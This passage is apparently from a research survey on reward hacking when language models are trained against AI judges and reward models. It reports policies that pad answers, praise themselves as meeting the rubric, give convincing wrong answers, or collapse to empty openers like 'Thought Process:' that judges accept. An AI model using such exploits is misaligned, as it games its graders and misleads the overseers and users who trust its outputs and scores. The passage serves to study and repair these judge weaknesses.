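The medical policy trained against gpt-4o-mini kept gaining reward almost to the end of training. Its score from the panel rose from 0.246 to a peak of 0.379 at step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. Its HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained against gpt-oss-120b reached 0.316 on HealthBench by step 450. Training against the weaker judge therefore still improved the policy on both measures, although the policy lost about a fifth of its HealthBench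 gain after step 200.

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 models to sort 53,447 cases of false credit by cause. In 36%, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some. In 35%, the judge credited a point that the answer implied but never stated, or stated without the required explanation. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the precise claim. For example, one criterion requires the answer to say that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy and so dilutes the blood. A lenient judge might accept an answer that only mentions changes in blood volume. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

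These mistakes probably reward length because each extra paragraph on roughly the right subject gives the judge another chance to find a criterion half met, even though none of the mistakes is a preference for length itself.

The panel is an imperfect reference. Against about 3,200 verdicts per field from medical and science experts, its members scored 79–81 on a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect. The training judge gpt-oss-120b scored 80, and gpt-4o-mini scored 75–76. So when gpt-oss-120b and the panel disagree, the panel is not clearly right, which makes the false-credit figures for gpt-oss-120b less reliable than those for gpt-4o-mini. Each configuration was also trained only once, though policies with 14 and 32 billion weights showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points in medicine.

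### When the rubric is at fault

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. To check for this, the researchers had the three panel models compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. For the medical policy trained against gpt-oss-120b, the models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a 1-to-7 scale, show where the trained policy did worse.

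| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training against the weaker judge, gpt-4o-mini, reduced overall quality more than training against gpt-oss-120b. The fall was about twice as large in medicine, and in science it was 1.65 points compared with 0.31.

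The contents of the rubrics plausibly explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about errors and unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the first group to 42.5%, while its score on the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which went from 25.6% to 60.4% because the same sentence can satisfy that criterion on almost any medical question.

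But the judges without a rubric also had instructions that affected the result. They had to rate conciseness, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. They also had to base the correctness rating on the number of false claims, from 5 points for one or two down to 1 point for five or more. A policy that writes three times as much will lose points on that scale even if the share of its claims that are false stays the same.

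That may be roughly what happened. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, answers that met more of the criteria that reward content tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but not a higher share of false claims (−0.01). A patient who reads the longer answer still sees more false statements, which is a real problem, but it doesn't mean that each claim is less likely to be true.

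### How much of the length is improvement

The same medical policy looks much better on HealthBench questions. Its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and its score rose from 0.212 to 0.308. Without a rubric, the panel's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, and the panel preferred the untrained policy in 57% of the pairs with a clear verdict. Some of the added text evidently supplied things physicians had asked for. Much of the apparent harm on the other medical prompts came with a larger increase in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

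It is also hard to attribute the length to a particular judge. Liu and colleagues trained against the same two judges on medical rubrics, and training against gpt-oss-120b produced longer answers than training against gpt-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues found the reverse. The two studies used different policies and rubrics, so how much answers grow seems to depend on the combination of judge, policy and rubric. A single ranking of judges by length bias would not have predicted both results.

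### Answers that praise themselves

CHERRL, the test environment for rubric judges, planted a bonus for self-praise, among other features. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) saw self-praise spread without a planted bonus. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on science questions with rubrics, using Qwen3-32B as the judge, and compared two ways of preparing a policy for reinforcement learning. One policy first imitated finished answers from a larger model that could see the rubric. The other wrote its own answers and got feedback on each word from a larger model that could also see the rubric.

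After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a phrase search flagged 75.2% of the imitating policy's answers, and 1.7% of the coached policy's, for referring to the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, for example, the imitating policy wrote that its answer contained the full derivation, that it was factual and at least 7,000 words long, and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave this answer full marks, but gave 0.648 to the coached policy's answer, which actually wrote out formulas.

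Wang, Shi and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers with a one-sentence instruction not to give credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone. The imitating policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the coached policy's went from 0.894 to 0.889. About half of the imitating policy's reward had therefore depended on the judge accepting the answers' claims about themselves. The size of the drop suggests that the judge could often detect the missing content but did not check for it until instructed.

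The judge's weakness can't be the whole explanation, because the same judge scored both policies. The imitating policy had learned from answers written to satisfy a rubric, and if some of these mentioned the rubric, reinforcement learning could have strengthened that habit. This would fit the arithmetic experiments, where a policy exploited a trigger word only if it already used the word sometimes. The imitating policy probably learned some science as well. In the paper's main comparison, gpt-4o-mini had to quote supporting text before it gave credit for content. It scored the larger version at 0.682 after imitation alone and 0.815 after reinforcement learning.

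The habit has also appeared elsewhere. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 study by He, Li and colleagues in which models fooled rubric judges by writing long evaluations of their own answers.

### Wrong answers that look right

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied judges with neither a rubric nor a reference answer. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, then judged whether its own answers were correct. Each round of training used 128 problems with four answers each. When the judge accepted one answer to a problem and rejected another, the two formed a pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Most runs had two rounds.

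As an independent measure, a program compared each final number with the dataset's solution, and neither the judge nor the training program received the result. Zhou also deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by requiring a rigid answer format with little room for reasoning, so that the judge would have many wrong answers to assess.

On 1,319 test problems, the judge accepted 71.6% of answers before training and 93.8% after it. The share of correct answers barely changed, from 20.9% to 20.2%, so training had replaced unconvincing wrong answers with convincing ones.

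Since the policy and the judge were the same model, training might have made the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade the trained policy's answers to 128 problems. It accepted 89% of the wrong ones, up from 65%. The share also rose for judges from other model families, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B and from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B. In a control run, the reward was based on exact matches with the dataset's solutions instead of the judge's verdicts. The judge's acceptance rate then stayed in line with accuracy, which rose by 3 points, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdicts and not from DPO itself.

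A short formula explains when this can go badly. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

$$\text{acceptance rate} - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,m \;\le\; 1 - a$$

If a policy gets 20% of problems right, the judge's acceptance rate can exceed the policy's accuracy by at most 80 points, and the trained policy came within about 6 points of that limit. At 84% accuracy, the limit is 16 points. When Zhou let the policies reason before answering, their accuracy was 76–88% and the gap was only 9–13 points. The judge's initial strictness also matters. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, which accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers before training.

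Zhou did not identify a surface feature that made the wrong answers convincing. The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average, with a clean structure and faulty arithmetic. When Gemma-3-12B was both policy and judge, the acceptance rate rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs. In those three, the answers became longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to 40–44%. The other two runs showed neither change. Chance therefore partly determines whether a policy learns to raise its acceptance rate without becoming more accurate, and writing longer answers is only one way to do it. The Gemma runs are also useful because most of this evidence comes from one family of models, Qwen. Gupta and Joshi counted 46 studies that trained a policy, and 44 of them used a Qwen model.

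Selection without training had a similar effect on programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote sixteen programs for each problem and judged them, while hidden unit tests measured whether they worked. With a single program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points. When the judge chose among sixteen, the gap grew to 59 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

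The judge, Qwen3-4B, solved 93% of the mathematics problems when it worked alone, so its errors did not come from an inability to solve them. When told to recompute the solution, it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. Seeing a finished solution apparently led the judge to accept it. Making the judge answer first requires a final answer that a program can compare, so the method can't be applied directly to medical advice or a letter.

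### Confidence

The best evidence from training on confident tone concerns reward models. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback tends to make models state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. The reward models used in that training gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of quality. Two modified versions of the reward reduced this overconfidence while keeping performance about the same, which suggests that the reward was at least partly responsible.

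Some newer reward models have a related weakness. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them on pairs of good answers and answers altered to exploit the grader. One type of alteration, "hedge stripping", removes words that express doubt. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B chose the good answer in only 21% of these pairs and FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-8B in 40%, where guessing would give 50%. The test involved no training.

The case for a general drift towards confidence under AI judges is still weak. The word "undoubtedly" swayed some judges in audits, but neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor Zhou compared stated confidence with accuracy, and two results point the other way. The medical policies learned to add disclaimers, and policies trained against Yue and Vance's strict judges learned to say "I don't know" about capitals they could name. A policy probably becomes surer or more cautious depending on which its judge rewards.

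### Separating style from content

Wang, Hao and colleagues note that several of the judge's biases act at once in ordinary training. If a policy learns to write longer answers with more headings and more disclaimers, any of these three traits may have raised its reward, or the reward may have come from correct facts that appeared alongside them. Counting traits before and after training can't show which of these raised the reward.

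Changing one thing at a time can help, as when Liu and colleagues added a length penalty. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tried something similar for style by rewording a trained policy's answers and scoring them again.

Their grader was a process reward model, trained to score each step of a solution, rather than an AI judge that follows a prompt. With Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B as the only reward, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. The average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 3–4%.

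They then had the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition rephrased without changing the mathematics. If the policy had earned its reward by reasoning better, the new wording should have made little difference.

| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained, but this does not mean the reasoning improved, because accuracy had barely moved. Tiwari and colleagues describe the policy's solutions as elaborate but flawed, and rewording a flawed argument leaves its elaborate structure in place. The 43% is therefore better read as the part of the gain that depended on exact wording than as the full effect of appearance.

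The comparison doesn't include rephrased solutions from the untrained policy, so rephrasing itself might account for some of the drop. A separate test suggests that this effect is small. Rephrasing a fixed set of solutions lowered the scores that the larger Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B gave them by only 0.02 on average, and making them wordier or terser lowered the scores by 0.03 to 0.04. If the smaller model responds similarly, an audit on fixed solutions would have found almost no sensitivity to style, even though a policy trained against that model gained 0.17 from wording alone.

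## Stock opening phrases and empty answers that judges accept

The trained policies described so far mostly still tried to answer the question. Some AI judges also accept responses that contain no answer, even when the judge's prompt includes the correct answer for comparison. A policy trained against such a judge can learn to stop answering questions altogether.

### A training run that ended in two words

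In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that they discovered the problem when one of their training runs failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and was instructed to output YES if the response's final answer matched the reference and NO if it didn't. The policy received a reward of 1 for a YES and 0 for a NO.

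During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence from the reference policy rose sharply. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only the words "Thought Process:" and nearly all the rest with some other promise to solve the problem. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

Zhao and colleagues describe only one collapsed run, but Gupta and Joshi report a second case. When Li, Wu and Liu trained a policy on mathematics against a pass-or-fail judge, five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed, most of them to empty outputs within about 170 steps. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related failure in models that handle images as well as text, in which policies converge on a high-scoring template whatever the input.

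### Which judges accept them

Zhao and colleagues tested how common the weakness was by giving a range of judges the same ten responses to thousands of questions. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the other six were reasoning openers, phrases that announce a solution without giving one. None of the ten answers any question, so every acceptance is a false positive.

The questions came from three mathematics sets of increasing difficulty (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and two general ones (Multi-subject and NaturalReasoning). The table shows the average acceptance rate across the ten responses, and the last column shows the highest rate for any single response on any of the five sets.

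| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 66.2 | 76.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 55.0 | 83.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 51.4 | 62.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 9.0 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 20.2 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 57.7 |
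| o1 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 37.3 |
| General-Verifier | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 87.0 |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers does not predict these rates well. On VerifyBench, a public test of judges that use reference answers, Llama3-70B gave the right verdict in 92.5% of cases and Qwen2.5-72B in 94.3%.

An average acceptance rate can also hide a flaw. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, accepted 14.7% of the empty responses on AIME. It almost never accepted six of the ten empty responses, but it accepted one opening phrase on 87% of the questions, and a policy needs only one such phrase to exploit the judge.

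Larger judges did not reliably have lower false-positive rates. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest (0.5 billion weights) had the lowest rate, but its verdicts barely agreed with GPT-4o's on ordinary answers. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion weights, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

### Judges that solve the problem themselves

Zhao and colleagues tentatively attribute the high rates in large models to judges solving the question themselves. They noticed that Claude 4 sometimes did this instead of following its instructions, then compared the reference answer with its own solution. A judge that does this outputs YES whenever it solves the problem correctly, regardless of what the policy wrote.

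Their own results allow a partial test. They also had four of the judges reason step by step before each verdict, and took the majority of five verdicts. If reasoning judges solve the problem themselves, they should accept empty responses most often on easy problems and least often on hard ones.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, bare verdict | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, with reasoning | 95.5 | 81.0 | 38.1 |
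| Qwen2.5-7B, bare verdict | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with reasoning | 87.6 | 51.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama3-70B, bare verdict | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| Llama3-70B, with reasoning | 96.7 | 82.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama3-8B, bare verdict | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 |
| Llama3-8B, with reasoning | 77.9 | 42.5 | 7.9 |

With reasoning, all four judges accepted answers less often as the problems got harder, which fits the explanation well. Llama3-70B's 57.4% on AIME is probably more than it could solve unaided, but a judge that can see the reference answer may produce reasoning that leads to that answer.

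The explanation works less well for bare verdicts. Llama3-8B accepted about four in five empty responses at every level of difficulty, though it can't have solved most of the AIME problems. Qwen2.5-72B accepted one opener on 90.5% of GSM8K questions and 90.9% of AIME questions. Zhao and colleagues did not test another possible explanation, that the layout of the prompt misleads the judge. The reference answer comes directly after the response, so an opener followed by the reference may look like one complete solution.

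To test whether the false positives came from the judge solving the question itself, the researchers removed the question from the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 54.0% to zero on AIME. On NaturalReasoning, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so self-solving can't account for most of the errors there. For open questions, the judge also often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

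The prompt may also explain an apparent conflict between two studies. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, tested Qwen2.5-72B on 13 kinds of empty or manipulative response to mathematics questions and found that it accepted only 1.2% on average. Their standard prompt for judges without special training left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers. The two studies also tested different responses. A developer who read only one of them could get the wrong idea of how safe this judge is.

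In Zhou's experiments on convincing wrong answers, making the judge write its own solution first nearly eliminated false positives, so solving the problem isn't harmful in itself. That judge had no reference answer and compared its solution with the policy's response, whereas a self-solving judge leaves the response out of the comparison.

### A rare flaw with a large reward

A judge's slight bias toward longer answers affects almost every group of answers, because answers nearly always differ in length. Each extra paragraph raises the score a little, and the answer must still meet the judge's other criteria. The flaw Zhao and colleagues found almost never matters at first, because an untrained policy rarely writes only an opening phrase. When it does, it receives the full reward. As *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out, a pass-or-fail objective treats accepted wrong answers the same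 as correct ones.

A KL penalty offers little protection against a reward this large. Suppose the reference policy gives only an opener once in a million answers, and the trained policy does so every time. That adds about 13.8 nats of KL divergence. With β at 0.01, the starting value in the collapsed run, the penalty is about 0.14. If the policy used to get 40% of questions right and the judge accepts 90% of openers, the average reward rises by 0.5. The calculation is rough, partly because the researchers also normalized the rewards.

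As with the planted triggers, never writing the empty answer can protect the policy. The run sampled four responses to each of 30,000 questions, or 120,000 in all. A response with a probability of one in a million would probably never have appeared, while one at one in a thousand would have appeared about 120 times, even without reinforcement. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the untrained policy stopped after an opener.

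*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses this reasoning to predict which flaws a policy will exploit. Before training, it measures how often the policy writes a certain kind of empty answer and how often the judge accepts it. The expected number of rewarded empty answers per training step is

$$N\,p\,f$$

where $N$ is the number of answers sampled per step, $p$ is the share that are empty in this way, and $f$ is the judge's false-positive rate on them. With $p$ at 4% and $f$ at 10%, the study expects about one per step, which implies that $N$ is about 250.

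The study's audit includes Qwen judges released in 2026. For one of them, the expected number of false positives stayed below 0.17 per step even at the highest measured $p$ of 4.4%, so the researchers did not train against it. This bound implies a false-positive rate below about 1.5%, far lower than the rates for Llama3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The low rate is encouraging, but it comes from tests on fixed strings, not from training.

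Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour training creates. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts two accounts. In one, training tolerates the grader's false positives, and any exploit the policy uses comes from the untrained model. In the other, training amplifies exploits. The collapsed run suggests that both can be true, since the policy could only learn from openers it sampled, but training then made them nearly all of its output.

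With the planted trigger "Certainly", policies put the opener in front of a real attempt. This policy wrote only the opener, probably because a full response ends in a final answer that the judge can compare with the reference and reject. Once nearly every response is empty, training has few correct answers left to reinforce.

### Judges that write and judges that only decide

Some judges may be harder to exploit than others because of how they reach a verdict. A generative judge writes text, often including its reasoning, before it decides, while a discriminative judge returns only the decision. Huang and colleagues compared the two by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, using GRPO without a KL penalty. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and the AI judge graded only the answers it rejected. This recovers correct answers in unusual formats, but the checker cannot overturn the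 judge's false positives.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one generative judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, for the task. On a fixed set of answers, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%. When the judge was used to train a policy, the reward it gave surged after about 450 steps, while the reward from GPT-4o, the independent standard, fell steeply towards the end of training. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish.

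The same thing happened on a second mathematics dataset (Skywork-OR1) and on a set of general science questions (WebInstruct-Verified). The table shows test scores after training on each. The first column gives the average over six mathematics benchmarks, and the second gives the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

| Grader used in training | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
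| None (before training) | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and General-Verifier | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The discriminative judge, xVerify-3B-Ia, showed little sign of being exploited. When the researchers trained a policy against it on the original mathematics dataset, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose without a late collapse. In tests on fixed responses, it accepted at most 1.1% of responses for each of six representative types of empty or manipulative response, compared with up to 28.5% for General-Verifier. GPT-4o is an imperfect standard because it also accepts some openers, but the benchmark scores also suggest that the policy did not exploit xVerify-3B-Ia.

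This comparison still covers very few judges. General-Verifier is generative too, and it improved on the rules in both columns of the table with no sign of exploitation. The judge that failed was also smaller and less accurate than xVerify-3B-Ia, and either difference could have mattered. That 1.5-billion-weight model accepted 23.6% of responses made of empty symbols before fine-tuning and 29.5% afterwards, yet the policy trained against the original version never exploited the flaw. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to find it. Since one policy did find it in the fine-tuned version, chance may also have played a part.

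They give two possible reasons why discriminative judges resist better. A response can mislead a generative judge's reasoning before the judge reaches a verdict, and training on plain right-or-wrong decisions may teach a judge to ignore irrelevant text. The first can't be the whole explanation, because Llama3-70B accepted most openers even when it returned a bare YES or NO. The second has some support, because Multi-sub RM, a judge fine-tuned to return only YES or NO, accepted 1.1% of the empty responses in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.

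### Training judges on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues tried to repair the flaw by adding to Multi-sub RM's training data, which consists of 160,000 responses with verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B, the same judge that approved the empty answers in the collapsed run. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 of the questions step by step and kept only the first sentence of each solution. These sentences usually restate the task, for example by saying that the solver needs to find a median, so the researchers labelled them all NO. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data and called the results Master-RMs.

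| Judge | Average accepted | Highest | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Multi-sub RM (7B) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.2% |

The repair did not make the judges noticeably worse at ordinary grading. But most of the improvement over Qwen2.5-7B came from the original 160,000 examples, which alone brought the average down to 1.1%. The truncated answers mainly fixed the remaining weak spots, such as openers on NaturalReasoning questions.

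None of the ten test responses appeared in the training data, so the judges did not memorize them. But the researchers already knew that these responses fooled other judges, and the truncated answers used in training resemble the test responses that are opening phrases. A policy in training could find quite different responses that fool the judge. Zhao and colleagues point out that they covered only phrases that begin a solution, not those that suggest its author has checked the result. They do not report training a policy against either Master-RM.

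Gupta and Joshi report that Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned their judge on inputs it had wrongly accepted, then tested it in training. Over ten runs, the fine-tuning cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. A new search still found inputs that the repaired judges accepted 8.75–31% of the time. The policies in those runs had not found these inputs, but a longer run or a different policy might.

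## Judge scores against an independent standard as training proceeds

Huang and colleagues could tell that their policy was exploiting its judge because they also had GPT-4o grade the same answers. Repeating this comparison throughout training shows when the reward stops tracking quality. Researchers first did this systematically for reward models, and have since done it for AI judges and human raters.

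### The curve for a reward model

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights as their gold standard. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always marked the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on these comparisons, then optimized a policy against each one and tracked the policy's gold score.

The results followed simple formulas in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the reference policy. The gold scores under best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning were

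$$G_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - c\,d), \qquad G_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - c \log d)$$

The reference policy scores zero, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold model's scores. The constant $a$ controls how fast the gold score rises at first, and $c$ controls how strongly further optimization reverses the gain. Both constants depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues fitted the formulas to data rather than deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, but it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

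The table works through the reinforcement learning formula with illustrative constants. In both columns $a$ is 0.8.

| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold score, $c$ = 0.4 | Gold score, $c$ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.98 | 1.54 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.57 |
| 64 | 8 | −0.25 | 1.41 |

The formula peaks at $d = e^{a/c - 1}$. With $c$ at 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.09 after 7.4 nats, and beyond 55 nats the policy is worse than when it started. With $c$ at 0.3, the gold score peaks at 1.59 after 28 nats. In the reinforcement learning experiments, $a$ hardly changed with the size of the reward model, while $c$ fell smoothly as the model grew. The two columns could therefore represent a smaller and a larger reward model, and a modest improvement in the grader can allow much more optimization before the gold score starts to fall.

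More training data for the reward model also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion weights started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

A KL penalty raised the proxy reward that policies reached at a given KL divergence, but not their gold score. It made the policy settle closer to the reference policy, much as stopping the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty helps only when it makes the policy settle near the peak gold score, and the developer needs a gold standard to find that peak.

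One of their examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy was a small reward model with 12 million weights. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among 100, the top answer was about a tornado and scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Among 30,000, it was about potholes and scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model. The gold model therefore rated the pothole answer above the sponge, which is the usual solution. The curves measure how far a policy departs from what the gold model rewards, and that model makes mistakes too.

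### Training directly on preferences

Zhou trained on a judge's verdicts with DPO, which needs no separate reward model. DPO instead treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as an answer's reward, an expression obtained by rearranging the exponential formula for the best policy. DPO might seem to avoid overoptimization, because training never searches for answers that a separate grader overrates.

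In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each. As the gold standard, they had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The models' win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With a weak constraint, the largest model did best after seeing a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

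Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but don't distinguish between these two formulas.

Model size made more difference here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant, especially with IPO. A likely reason is that the policy also acts as the reward model in these methods, so a smaller policy is also a cruder reward model.

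Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to training data that leaves much of the policy undetermined. DPO's loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of two compared answers, not on how much probability goes to answers that nobody compared. Suppose the data contains only two contradictory comparisons, one preferring answer A to B and the other B to A. A policy that gives A and B half the probability each minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives nearly all the probability to a third answer, as long as A and B remain equally likely. In a small simulation, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the training data.

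Length was one of the features that the models extrapolated. An answer's length alone predicted more of its implicit reward for small models than for large ones, and more under a tight KL constraint than under a loose one. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little freedom to change, relies more on simple features. A tight constraint would then limit how far the policy changes, but a larger share of that change would go into length.

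They also tried DPO with a length penalty. Its length-adjusted win rates were higher, but they still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and at low divergence the penalized model did worse than the standard one. The penalty did not stop overoptimization, so the models must also have been exploiting something other than length.

### How many comparisons a KL budget needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. The quality of each possible answer follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the only information about quality comes from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers. For a policy that stays within a KL budget $K$, the average gain in quality is at most

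$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that any given answer is a candidate for the current prompt.

The second limit exists because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and provide no information about any others. At best, the policy can choose the best of the answers compared. The expected best of $N$ draws from a bell curve grows only as $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations, so extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1 + 2pM)$, moving further from the reference policy cannot raise the ceiling, but it can still lead the policy to exploit errors.

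With $p$ at its maximum of 1, 600 comparisons support a budget of 7.1 nats and a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, while 300,000 comparisons support 13.3 nats and at most 5.2 standard deviations. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only 37%, and doubling the data adds at most 0.7 nats to the useful budget.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a reward model of 70 billion weights as the gold standard and Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights as proxies. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached with each. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve based on $\log M$ fit almost equally well, explaining 99.0%, but the square root fit better in tests with the larger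 proxies. Linear growth in $M$ explained only 57%.

The experiments have not yet tested the rule on human preferences or in an actual training run. They all selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy. The rule also gives no budget for an AI judge that only follows a prompt, because developers did not fit that judge to a known number of comparisons. It is more relevant to judges that developers fine-tune for a task.

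### A stronger AI judge as the gold standard

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted Gao and colleagues' design to judges of this kind in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. (This is a different group from Liu, Harrington and colleagues, who trained policies on medical rubrics.) The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, which scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights to reproduce those scores, then used these judges to train three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. As training went on, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

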